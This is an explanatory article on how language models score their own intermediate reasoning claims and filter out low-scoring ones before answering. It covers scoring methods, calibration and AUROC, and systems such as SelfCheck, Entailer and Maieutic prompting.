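# How Language Models Score and Filter Their Own Reasoning Claims Before Answering

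## What is self-scored filtering of reasoning claims?

Self-scored filtering is a method in which a language model checks its own reasoning before it answers a question. The model writes out intermediate claims, scores each one for how likely it is to be correct, drops those that score below a cut-off, and answers from the rest. The method relies on the hope that a model that makes a false statement in the middle of an argument will still mark it as false when asked about it alone.

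An early example shows why this filtering is useful. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) built *Entailer*, a question-answering system that supports its answers with short proofs. They needed bad proofs as training material, so they turned off the checks in an early version and asked it to prove wrong answers. It produced one proof that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs.

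Suppose a model argues that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The conclusion follows from the premises, so checking the argument for coherence finds no error. A filter has to find the one false claim. The claims first have to be separated, because a single score for "a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs" would either discard the true half or keep the false half. The model then scores each claim in a separate pass, called a discrimination step. Say it gives 0.97 to "a rabbit is an animal" and 0.08 to "animals have six legs" (the numbers are invented). With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes the second claim, and the model answers using what remains.

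Some systems filter after the reasoning is complete, while others filter as they go. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026), the model writes one new step and then accepts or rejects it. If it rejects the step, it tries again from the same prefix, meaning the problem plus the steps accepted so far.

### Why one false claim can spoil the rest

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes a series of steps before its answer, and each step may contain one or more claims. The model generates text piece by piece, using everything already written as input for the next piece. A false claim in step two is therefore part of the input for step three.

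Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found this in GPT-4. Asked whether 9677 is prime, the model wrongly said no and justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When asked in a fresh session whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly said no. Across three sets of questions designed to provoke such mistakes, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false supporting claims when it was shown them separately, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. This is direct evidence on self-scored claims, because each model judged claims it had written. However, a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%, because the figures cover only false claims and don't measure how often a model would keep true ones.

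Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023) note in *SelfCheck* that even a low error rate per step can add up to a high chance of at least one bad step in a long chain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% for steps that follow a correct step, in tasks where the model must keep track of a changing state. If that rate stayed constant, a chain of twenty steps would have only about a 53% chance of containing no errors. The rate rose to 8.9% after an incorrect step. One would expect this rise if errors make later errors more likely, but some of it may reflect hard stretches of a problem, where errors would cluster anyway.

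*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can respond to a false reasoning step. It can ignore the step, correct it openly, or build on it. In one example of building on an error, the researchers planted the claim that if A is left of B and B is left of C, then A must be right of C. Gemma-2-9B concluded that the order from left to right is C, A, B.

Errors do the most damage early in a chain of reasoning, when many later steps can build on them. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics. Over 85% of the first invalid steps came in the first 30% of the chain, and the later steps mostly followed sensibly from a wrong premise. In more than 20% of the failed chains, restarting from the last valid step led to a correct answer at least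 once, so a good part of the failures did not come from a lack of ability. Filtering might therefore help, provided something can find the bad step.

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a ready-made first step containing the reasoning of a correct solution, either unchanged or with the answer shifted by 1 or 10. With the altered step, final accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 71.4% to 37.0% in Qwen3-8B. A nearly complete solution with a wrong number in it is more likely to mislead a model than most false claims, so these drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary early error.

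By contrast, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* that nine open-weight reasoning models mostly recovered when their reasoning was interrupted with wrong steps, invented facts or irrelevant text. They recovered less well when the interruption came early, and the smallest model did worst. Recovery also took extra reasoning. An invented mathematical fact lengthened the reasoning by 11 to 21% in seven of the nine models, and by 392% in another. The test used only problems that every model could already solve, where recovery is probably easiest.

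Late errors can do more damage than early ones. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that on grade-school mathematics problems, a wrong number planted in the last of four steps cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 51.69%, compared with 14.64% for one planted in the second step. Early errors can still be harmful because more reasoning depends on them, but a late error leaves the model little text in which to notice and correct it. A filter would therefore need to check both early and late steps.

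Error propagation also makes it harder to say what a "correct" claim is. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a model that drops a pair of brackets from a logical expression and then evaluates the altered expression correctly. Each later step follows from the one before it, but none of them helps solve the original problem. The researchers avoided having to classify such steps by cutting off every chain after its first error. A filter that runs on a finished chain has to judge them, and it may discard the original mistake but keep several steps that follow from it.

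### Selection, revision and outside verifiers

Three other procedures resemble claim filtering closely enough that their results often get cited as if they were about it.

In answer selection, a model produces several complete solutions and a rule picks among them. The usual rule is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, which samples the same question many times and takes the most common answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) also uses the share of samples that agree as a measure of confidence. Answer selection does not remove claims from within a solution. SelfCheck is a borderline case because it checks individual steps but then merges the checks into one weight per solution and lets the solutions vote. Success at selection suggests that a model's scores carry some information about correctness. But a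 score that works well for solutions may work poorly for individual claims, because a solution can reach the right answer through a false claim or go wrong in its last line after many true ones.

In revision, a model criticises its answer and rewrites it, so a failure could come from either finding the fault or fixing it. In their review of earlier work, von Recum and colleagues report that older models often changed right answers to wrong ones when they revised without outside hints. Another study they describe found that models could fix an error once told where it was, but struggled to locate the first error themselves. Filtering also depends on locating errors, although it doesn't require fixing them.

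The most similar method is external verification, in which a separately trained model does the scoring. Liao and colleagues, for example, used a process reward model, a network trained to rate individual reasoning steps, to choose the 16 most promising of 64 opening passages, and discarded the rest. The discarding works as it would in a self-scored filter, and such results show what good scores could achieve. They do not show that the model that wrote the claims could have produced those scores, because a separately trained scorer need not make the same mistakes. Results from Miao and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. On two of three mathematics benchmarks, GPT-4's answers were slightly more accurate when the weaker GPT-3.5 checked them than when GPT-4 checked its own (88.1% against 86.9%, and 81.2% against 80.9%). On the hardest benchmark, self-checking was more accurate,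 51.3% to 48.9%. The gaps are small, and each rests on 500 questions at most, but the researchers' explanation, that two different models make less correlated mistakes, is plausible.

### The four outcomes and the ROC curve

A filter makes one decision about each claim, and the claim is either correct or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. Here are invented counts for 100 claims at some fixed threshold:

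| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 72 | 8 (false rejections) | 80 |
| Wrong claims | 5 (retained errors) | 15 | 20 |

Filtering reduces the share of wrong claims from 20% to about 6.5% (5 of the 77 remaining claims). It also removes eight correct claims, any of which the answer might have needed.

Two rates describe the filter at this threshold. The true positive rate is the share of correct claims that it keeps, 72 out of 80, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong claims that it keeps, 5 out of 20, or 25%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, and lowering it does the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, so it describes the scores without depending on any one threshold.

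The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, if three correct claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong claim. The correct claim scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

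In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. These results may not carry over to claim filtering, partly because the scores rated whole answers. Also, if a study pools easy and hard questions, a model can get a fairly high AUROC by giving high scores on the easy questions and low ones on the hard. A claim filter has to distinguish between claims about the *same* question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't help it.

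### Good ranking, bad calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of claims scored 0.8 are correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort claims into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of claims that are correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of claims in it.

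A model can easily be well calibrated without its confidence scores ranking right answers above wrong ones. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for filtering because any threshold keeps every answer or none.

The reverse case matters more in practice. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) gives an example with just two answers, a wrong one scored 0.9 and a right one scored 0.99. The AUROC is 1 because the right answer scores higher, but the average score is about 0.95 when only half of the answers are correct. Someone who treats the scores as probabilities of being correct and sets the threshold at 0.5 will keep both answers, while a threshold of 0.95 would keep only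 the right one.

Real models show a milder form of this. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) had open models answer trivia questions and then asked each model whether its answer was correct. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", and it again applied to the whole answer. Gemma3 4B reached an AUROC of 0.775 with a calibration error of 0.411, so its scores ranked answers fairly well but differed from the actual rates of correct answers by 41 percentage points on average.

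Bad calibration is the less serious of the two faults because, given some labelled examples, rescaling the scores can bring them closer to the observed frequencies. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it can't correct scores that put false claims above true ones.

### What a filter needs

Filtering therefore requires scores that separate true claims from false ones. It also requires a threshold that suits the scale of those scores and the relative seriousness of the two kinds of mistake; there is no particular reason to use 0.5 if the model rates nearly everything above 0.9. The third requirement, which people tend to forget, is an answering stage that can work with the remaining claims. In the rabbit example, a perfect filter removes "animals have six legs" and leaves "a rabbit is an animal", which is true but doesn't establish how many legs a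 rabbit has. The model must then generate better claims, answer without a supporting argument, or decline to answer. If the discarded claim is still in the text the model works from, the model may answer "six" anyway.

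## How does a model score its own claims?

Researchers get scores from a model in four main ways. They can ask it whether a claim is true and measure the probability it assigns to the word "true". They can ask it to state a confidence level or a verdict. They can check how probable the claim's words were when the model generated them. They can also have the model rewrite the passage several times and count how often the claim reappears. All four methods work without extra training, although researchers have also trained models to produce acceptance scores. Most tests scored whole answers rather than single claims.

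### The probability of "true"

A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. A true-or-false question therefore yields a graded score as well as a verdict. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this method, known as P(True), on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Adapted to the rabbit example, their prompt looks like this:

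```
Question: How many legs does a rabbit have?
Proposed claim: Animals have six legs.
Is the proposed claim:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed claim is:
```

The score is the probability that the model continues with "(A)". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses that probability as it stands, while *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) divides it by the combined probability of the two verdicts:

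score = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

The choice of method can change whether a claim passes a threshold. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "True", 0.15 to "False" and 0.25 to other words. The first method scores the claim at 0.60 and the second at 0.80, so a threshold of 0.7 would discard the claim under the first method and keep it under the second.

Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged their own answers less accurately than answers from elsewhere. Models of every size were better at separating right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. One explanation is that a model's own mistakes tend to be statements it rates as nearly as plausible as the truth. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were badly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration rather than ranking. Showing the model five of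 its own attempts at the question before it judged one of them also helped, but less for code and mathematics solutions than for short answers.

Those tests scored whole answers, but *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applied P(True) to single claims. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters wrote biographies, GPT-3.5 split them into separate claims and turned each one into a question, and the same LLaMA model then scored its own claims. These claims were biographical facts, not reasoning. The model tended to be overconfident, and the researchers trained it further to correct this.

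P(True) is least useful against falsehoods the model learned in training, because the judgement relies on the same learned information as the claim. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had five small models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge their own answers. Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, but only 0.667 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. TinyLlama, the smallest model, scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA, which means its wrong answers usually got higher scores than its right ones. The drop between the two question sets is consistent with misconceptions being the cause, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the sets also differ in other ways.

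The wording of the prompt can also change the scores. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 0.620 with a prompt that described the task as auditing an answer, and 0.548 with a plain prompt. Phalod also tested a model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and its scores were close to chance or below it. But the test did not let the model reason, and it answered only 28% of the ARC questions correctly, so this result is weak evidence about how reasoning models judge themselves in normal use.

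### Stated numbers and verdicts

The simplest method is to ask the model, for example, "How confident are you that this claim is correct? Reply with a number from 0 to 100." The score is the model's answer divided by 100. This works even when a company gives users only the model's text and not its token probabilities.

Models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four open models write two percentages after every step of a mathematics solution: their confidence in that step, and their confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then found the first wrong step in each faulty solution, using the reference solution but without seeing the percentages. At that step, the models' average confidence in the step was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Their confidence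 in the solution so far fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of the errors in Llama-3.1-8B, and at no more than 1.6% in the other three models. When Theron compared steps at the same position in the chain, the AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561, so the percentages were little or no better than chance at separating wrong steps from correct ones.

This is direct evidence against having models score their own steps, but it is limited because none of the four was a reasoning model and they gave their scores while still solving the problem. A separate discrimination step might do better, since having just written a step makes a model likely to continue as if the step were right.

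A score written into the reasoning also becomes input for the next step. When Theron replaced the stated confidence at an error with 10%, the models corrected the error 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the number was 95%. But putting 10% after a correct step cut the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. A filter's scores should therefore stay out of the text the model continues from, unless the aim is to steer the model.

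A yes-or-no verdict is coarser still, because it gives a single point on the ROC curve, with no threshold to adjust if the model accepts too much. Miao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-3.5, asked directly whether a full solution was correct, accepted 98% of both right and wrong solutions to grade-school problems and every solution to competition problems.

Stated numbers also work badly when one kind of mistake must be very rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared them with scores taken from the probability of the verdict word, in tasks where a model had to detect unsafe or hallucinated text. With false alarms held to 1%, the stated numbers caught only 15.5% of the cases when the model reasoned first and 10% when it didn't, and the probability scores did better. The likely reason is that models favour a few round numbers, so many scores tie at 95 or 100 and no threshold can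 separate them. The same problem would arise when models score their own claims, although these tasks didn't involve that.

### The probability of the claim's words

Scores can also come from the generation itself, with no second question. The model gave each token of the claim a probability when it wrote it, and *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes the basic method of multiplying these together. In practice, researchers usually add the logarithms, which gives the same ranking:

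log p(claim) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)

Each probability depends on the question and on all the text before that token. Say the model wrote "Animals have six legs" as four tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.98 (the numbers are invented). There are three common ways to turn them into one score:

| Score | Log-probability | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
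| Sum over the tokens | −1.79 | 0.17 |
| Average per token | −0.45 | 0.64 |
| Minimum | −1.61 | 0.20 |

The sum penalises long claims. A claim of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of only 0.36. Averaging removes this penalty but hides a single low-probability word among several likely ones. The minimum identifies that word, here "six", which is useful in arithmetic because one wrong digit can make the claim false.

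*From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026) describes SpecGuard, a system in which a small model drafts each reasoning step and a larger model rewrites any step that scores below a threshold. The score is a weighted average of the step's lowest token log-probability, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a measure of how strongly the step draws on the question and earlier steps through the model's attention mechanism. On 500 competition problems, SpecGuard reached 85.4% accuracy with a pair of Qwen mathematics models, compared with 83.0% for the larger model alone. A version without the attention score reached 83.2%, so the token probabilities alone probably contributed little. The gains also depend on a stronger model to rewrite steps, which a self-scored filter lacks.

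All of these scores are flawed because they measure how predictable the wording was. *STEP* (2026) notes that a model can give a high probability to a fluent wrong answer and a low one to a correct answer. A filter can reject a correct answer simply because there are many ways to say it. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which split the probability between them, so each scores lower than the underlying fact should.

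Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, compared ways of scoring answers on TruthfulQA. For PaLM-2, a Google model, the summed log-probability of an answer had an AUROC of 0.398 and the average had 0.501. Asking the model whether its answer was correct and taking the probability of "Yes" gave 0.738. But for GPT-3 the same question gave only 0.485, which is no better than chance (0.5). In Phalod's tests of Qwen2.5-7B, the sum did much better than the average on ARC-Challenge (0.753 against 0.555) and better than P(True) on TruthfulQA (0.742 against 0.667). The sum sometimes selected a different answer, so these figures don't all describe the same answers. Still, the summed score takes no extra computation, so a separate discrimination step is worth adding only if it beats the sum.

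Token probabilities have another weakness in long chains. Once the model has made a mistake, the steps that follow from it can be easy to predict and so get high scores. One remedy is to carry doubt forward. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, used a score that blends each step's own confidence q with the running confidence p of the chain:

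pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁

With δ set to 0.5, a step scored 0.9 that follows a chain scored 0.4 would get 0.65. This makes it harder for a confident step to pass when it depends on a doubtful one, but it also lowers the score of a true claim that merely comes after a doubtful one.

### Agreement between fresh samples

Facts a model has learned should stay the same across repeated answers, while invented details are likely to change. A claim's agreement score is the share of fresh samples that support it, so a claim supported by seven of ten samples scores 0.7. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) scored each sentence of articles written by GPT-3 this way, using five comparison methods that ranged from matching short word sequences to asking a language model. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) scores individual facts, which is closer to claim filtering because a sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one.

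Reasoning steps are harder to compare, because two correct solutions may have no steps in common. So for each step, Gani and colleagues gave the model the problem and all the earlier steps, had it write ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and counted how many were consistent with the original step. They scored at most 20 steps in each chain, but even that can take 200 continuations and 40,000 tokens.

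Scoring by agreement misses a falsehood that the model repeats every time. If all ten samples say that animals have six legs, the claim scores 1.0. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. Four kinds of error detector, not all of them based on agreement, had trouble with these errors, but adding a second model helped.

Fixing the prefix also lets errors from earlier steps go undetected. If an earlier step contains the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677, most continuations will conclude that 9677 is not prime, and the conclusion will get a high score. Sampling can reject good steps too. A clever substitution that the model finds once in ten attempts will score 0.1 even if it is correct.

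### SelfCheck's four stages

In 2023, Miao and colleagues introduced SelfCheck, an early attempt to get around some of these problems. They reasoned that models have seen far more examples of solving problems than of checking solutions, so having the model redo a step might work better than asking it whether the step is right. The redone step has to aim at the same result as the original so that the two can be compared.

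Their worked example asks for the area enclosed by the complex numbers z for which the real part of 1/z is 1/6. With z = x + yi, the model correctly derived 6x = x² + y². It then tried to complete the square and got (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4, which is wrong. SelfCheck handles that step as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and the solution up to this step, and states in one sentence what the step is for. Here the purpose is to put the equation into the standard form of a circle.
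2. It picks out the premises that the step directly relies on. Here it needs only 6x = x² + y².
3. In a separate call, the model carries out the step again from the stated purpose and the premises, without seeing the original. It finds a circle with centre (3, 0) and radius 3, which is correct.
4. It compares the two versions and decides whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related to it. Here it contradicts the original.

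The results for all the steps then go into a single score for the solution:

w = 2 × sigmoid(−C − 0.3U), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + eˣ⁻) with eˣ⁻ standing for e to the power −x

C is the number of contradicted steps, and U is the number of steps with an inconclusive comparison. If every step is supported, w is 1. With one contradiction and one inconclusive result, w = 2 / (1 + e¹·³), or about 0.43. Supported steps add nothing to the score, because a solution isn't more trustworthy just because it is longer.

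With these weights, one contradiction alone gives a score of 0.54, while four inconclusive comparisons give 0.46. A long, correct solution could therefore score lower than a short one with a detected error, if many of its steps could reasonably have taken another form. The score w can be used to weight votes or to reject whole solutions that fall below a threshold, but the separate results from the fourth stage would be more useful for filtering claims.

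To find out which parts mattered, the researchers compared the method with simpler checks on 100 questions from MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions and did all the checking. Accuracy here is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected, so guessing would give 50%.

| Method of checking | Verification accuracy |
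|---|---|
| SelfCheck, all four stages | 66.7% |
| Direct check of each step against the collected premises, with one worked example | 64.2% |
| The same without the example | 63.1% |
| Single-stage check of each step | 57.2% |
| Single check of the whole solution | 55.0% |

Checking step by step was barely better than checking the whole solution at once. Collecting the relevant premises before checking each step gave the largest gain, 5.9 points. Redoing the step instead of checking it directly added 3.6 points, or 2.5 if the direct check had an example to follow. The test used only 100 questions, so the smaller differences could be noise. The results are for a 2023 model, and current models may be much better at checking a step directly.

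SelfCheck assumes the earlier steps are correct, so it passes a step that follows correctly from a false one. In the circle example, the next step reads off a centre of (3/2, 0) from the faulty equation, and a fresh attempt from the same equation would give the same centre. SelfCheck also assumes that each step has the right purpose. If the model sets out to calculate the wrong quantity, the regenerated step will calculate the same quantity and support the original. As with any method based on resampling, a model that makes the same mistake twice will confirm its own error.

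### Comparisons on reasoning models

More recent studies have compared the scoring methods on reasoning models, which work through long chains of thought before they answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on one science benchmark and three mathematics competitions. It judged each chain as a whole, by whether the final answer was right. The method it proposes, prefix consistency, cuts a chain off three quarters of the way through, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether it reaches the same answer. The table gives the AUROC over the twenty combinations of model and benchmark.

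| Score | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix consistency | 0.537 | 0.801 | 0.688 |
| P(True) | 0.441 | 0.724 | 0.566 |
| Token confidence near the end of the chain | 0.349 | 0.755 | 0.566 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.436 | 0.606 | 0.530 |

Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. Stated confidence barely distinguished right chains from wrong ones. For Ministral3-14B, token confidence had an AUROC below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so the model was usually more confident in its wrong chains than in its right ones.

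Even the best of these scores lets many errors through. On the AIME 2025 competition, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, returned to its original answer 95.5% of the time when that answer was right, but also 61.7% of the time when it was wrong, so a filter that kept every answer the model returned to would have kept most of the wrong ones.

Del and colleagues found much better results for stated confidence than Iwase and colleagues did. Across three reasoning models, confidence stated in a single sample had an average AUROC of 0.713 in mathematics, 0.738 in other technical subjects and 0.685 in the humanities. Most of the gap is probably due to how the two studies calculated AUROC. Del and colleagues pooled easy and hard questions, which can inflate the figure, while Iwase and colleagues compared right and wrong chains for the same problem, which is closer to a claim filter's task. The studies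 also used different models and benchmarks.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measurement can change whether stated confidence or token probabilities look like the better score, even when the answers are identical. This may be why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions.

Combining methods looks more promising than choosing one. Del and colleagues averaged stated confidence and agreement between samples with equal weight. In mathematics, this combination reached an AUROC of 0.842 with only two samples, compared with 0.814 for stated confidence averaged over up to eight samples and 0.794 for agreement between eight samples. The gain makes sense if the two scores miss different errors. A model may repeat a wrong answer while expressing some doubt about it, or state 95% confidence in an answer that changes on the next attempt. These figures, too, describe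 whole answers pooled across questions.

Gani and colleagues scored individual steps and found that different methods gave different scores to the same chains. For QwQ-32B on a set of multi-step reasoning puzzles, the average score was 0.665 from token probabilities and 0.806 from agreement between continuations. For a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, token probabilities gave the higher average, 0.909 compared with 0.734 from agreement. Because the scores differ this much, a threshold chosen for one kind of score can't simply be reused for another. The study compared these scores with how confident the model's language sounded, not with whether each step was correct, so it doesn't show which method was more accurate.

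## How do systems answer from the claims that survive?

After a model scores its claims, the system can handle low scores in several ways, and the choice determines how much harm a wrong score does. It can delete the doubtful claims and answer from the rest, or use the scores to choose between competing lines of reasoning. It can also keep every claim but give the doubtful ones less weight, or discard the whole chain of reasoning and answer the question directly.

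| Response to a low score | What the model answers from | What a false rejection costs |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | The remaining claims | A premise that the answer may need |
| Prune the branch | Another line of reasoning | The good path, unless another branch finds it again |
| Lower the weight | All the claims, unequally | Some of the claim's influence |
| Abandon the chain | The question alone | Whatever the reasoning would have added |

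Many systems combine two or more of these methods. The best-known ones date from 2022 to 2024 and used models much weaker than current ones, so their absolute accuracy means little now, but the comparisons within each study still show where the gains came from.

### Entailer's proofs

Entailer, whose early version produced the six-legged rabbit, works backwards from the possible answers. It turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement, such as "a magnet will stick to a belt buckle", and searches for a proof of it. A single language model with 11 billion parameters writes premises that might together imply the statement, and scores both whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the statement. Both scores come from the probability of the word "true", as in P(True).

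The model rates its own claims, but Tafjord and colleagues had trained it to do so, partly on about 7,000 premises and 3,400 inferences that crowdworkers had labelled. A model that is only prompted to rate its claims might do so less well.

The search for a proof goes like this:

1. The model writes several sets of premises (six for each answer option in the most accurate version).
2. It scores every premise and every inference. The system drops a set if any of these scores is below 0.5.
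3. The system multiplies the scores within each remaining set, including the score for the inference, and keeps the set with the highest product.
4. It then tries to prove each premise in the same way, down to a depth of three.

In the fourth stage, a premise has a direct score, which the model gives when asked whether the premise is true, and a second score, which is the product from its best proof. The system keeps the proof only if the product is higher than the direct score.

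Suppose a proof needs the claim that a suit of armour conducts electricity, and the model scores it directly at only 0.60 (the numbers are invented, but Tafjord and colleagues mention this claim as one the model was unsure about). The model then generates two premises, "a suit of armour is made of metal" at 0.90 and "metals conduct electricity" at 0.95, and scores the inference at 0.90. The product is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.77, which is higher than 0.60, so the system keeps this proof of the claim and uses 0.77 as the claim's score in the larger argument. If the inference had scored 0.65, the product would have been 0.56, and the system would have dropped the proof and left the claim as an unsupported premise at 0.60.

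The answer options are an exception. Each one gets a proof of at least one step, even if its direct score is higher than the proof's, so that every answer comes with reasons. The system then chooses the option with the highest proof score.

Multiplying scores penalises long proofs. If every premise and inference scores 0.95, a proof with two premises has three factors and scores 0.86. Proving each of those premises from two more gives seven factors and a score of 0.70, and another round gives fifteen factors and 0.46. Comparing each premise's proof with its direct score limits this penalty. A premise with a direct score of 0.95 is left unproved unless its proof scores higher, which requires two premises and an inference at about 0.99 each. The proof therefore grows only where the model can replace a claim with more certain ones.

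Some penalty for length makes sense, since a longer argument has more places to go wrong. But multiplying the scores treats them as independent, which makes the product too low if the claims tend to be true or false together. The comparison also puts proofs at a slight disadvantage, because a proof score estimates whether one argument is sound, while a direct score estimates whether the claim is true, and a true claim can have an unsound argument.

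Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer on 500 questions from OBQA, a set of science questions that usually need more than one fact, and 557 from QuaRTz, which asks how one quantity affects another. Choosing answers by proof score gave 75.2% accuracy on OBQA and 75.4% on QuaRTz. Choosing by direct score gave 75.2% and 74.1%, which was not significantly different. The proofs took about six minutes per question at full depth.

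Entailer's gain was in its explanations. Six annotators compared 100 of its one-step proofs with explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system, without knowing that they came from different systems. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They also rated about 90% of Entailer's premises as correct and only one as plainly wrong. The comparison covered only correct answers, so the ratings don't show how convincing the proofs of wrong answers were.

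On OBQA, Entailer got 51 questions wrong that the direct scores got right. Overall accuracy was equal, so Entailer must also have got about as many right that the direct scores got wrong. A third of the 51 failures came from a false premise that had passed the model's own check, such as the claim that plants in a desert grow closer together to conserve water. Nearly half came from bad reasoning, most often because a premise repeated the answer in slightly different words. Checking whether premises are true does little to catch these repetitions, because a model that wrongly rates the answer as true will probably rate the paraphrase as true, and the paraphrase trivially implies the answer.

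The study did not measure how accurate the answers would be if the system kept every proof. Tafjord and colleagues argued that unfiltered explanations would necessarily be worse. That is a reasonable claim about explanations, but it does not establish how much the filter contributed to the choice of answers.

### Maieutic prompting

Entailer scores claims one at a time, so it can accept two claims that contradict each other. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) presents a method that looks for such contradictions when answering true-or-false questions. GPT-3 writes explanations for why a statement would be true and why it would be false. It then does the same for the explanations, which produces a tree of claims that can't all be right.

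The first filter removes unstable claims. The model judges each claim and its negation. If it labels both true or both false, the system can't use its judgement and prunes branches that end in that claim.

Each remaining claim gets a weight based on how strongly the model prefers it to its negation. Pairs of statements also get weights when one supports or contradicts the other. A weighted MAX-SAT solver then labels every statement, including the original one, as true or false to minimize the total weight of the violated preferences and relations.

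For example, suppose a model is judging the statement "a whale can drown". It has written "whales breathe air" in support, with a weight of 0.9, and "whales have gills" against, with a weight of 0.3, and each relation has a weight of 1 (again, the numbers are invented). If the statement is true, the solver loses the least weight, 0.3, by labeling the claim about gills false. If the statement is false, the solver loses at least 0.9, because it has to label the claim about breathing air false. It therefore answers "true". The false claim about gills passed the first filter, but the claim about breathing air outweighed it.

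On three benchmarks of commonsense questions, the method was up to 20% more accurate than other ways of prompting. Part of this gain came from RoBERTa, a separate language model that the best version used as a verifier, rather than from self-scoring. Without it, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 65.6%. The method also can't correct a set of false claims that agree with one another and that the model scores well above their negations.

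### Pruning during the search

Beam search applies the scores while the model is still reasoning. The system holds a fixed number of partial chains, extends each one in several ways, and keeps only some of the results for the next round. In *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) used self-scores to decide which results to keep. Their main model was Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and in the mathematics tests each step was a line of a Python program.

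After writing a step, the same model sees the question and the chain so far and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the step is correct. The probability of the "correct" option is the self-score, C. The search also uses P, the probability of the step's words when the model generated them. The score of a chain with t steps is

E = √(P₁C₁) × √(P₂C₂) × … × √(PₜCₜ)

The general formula allows unequal weights for P and C, but the researchers weighted them equally in all the main tests, which gives the square roots. With k partial chains and n continuations of each, every round has kn candidates. The system samples k of them with probabilities based on exp(E/τ). When τ is small, it nearly always picks the highest-scoring candidates, and a larger τ gives more variety.

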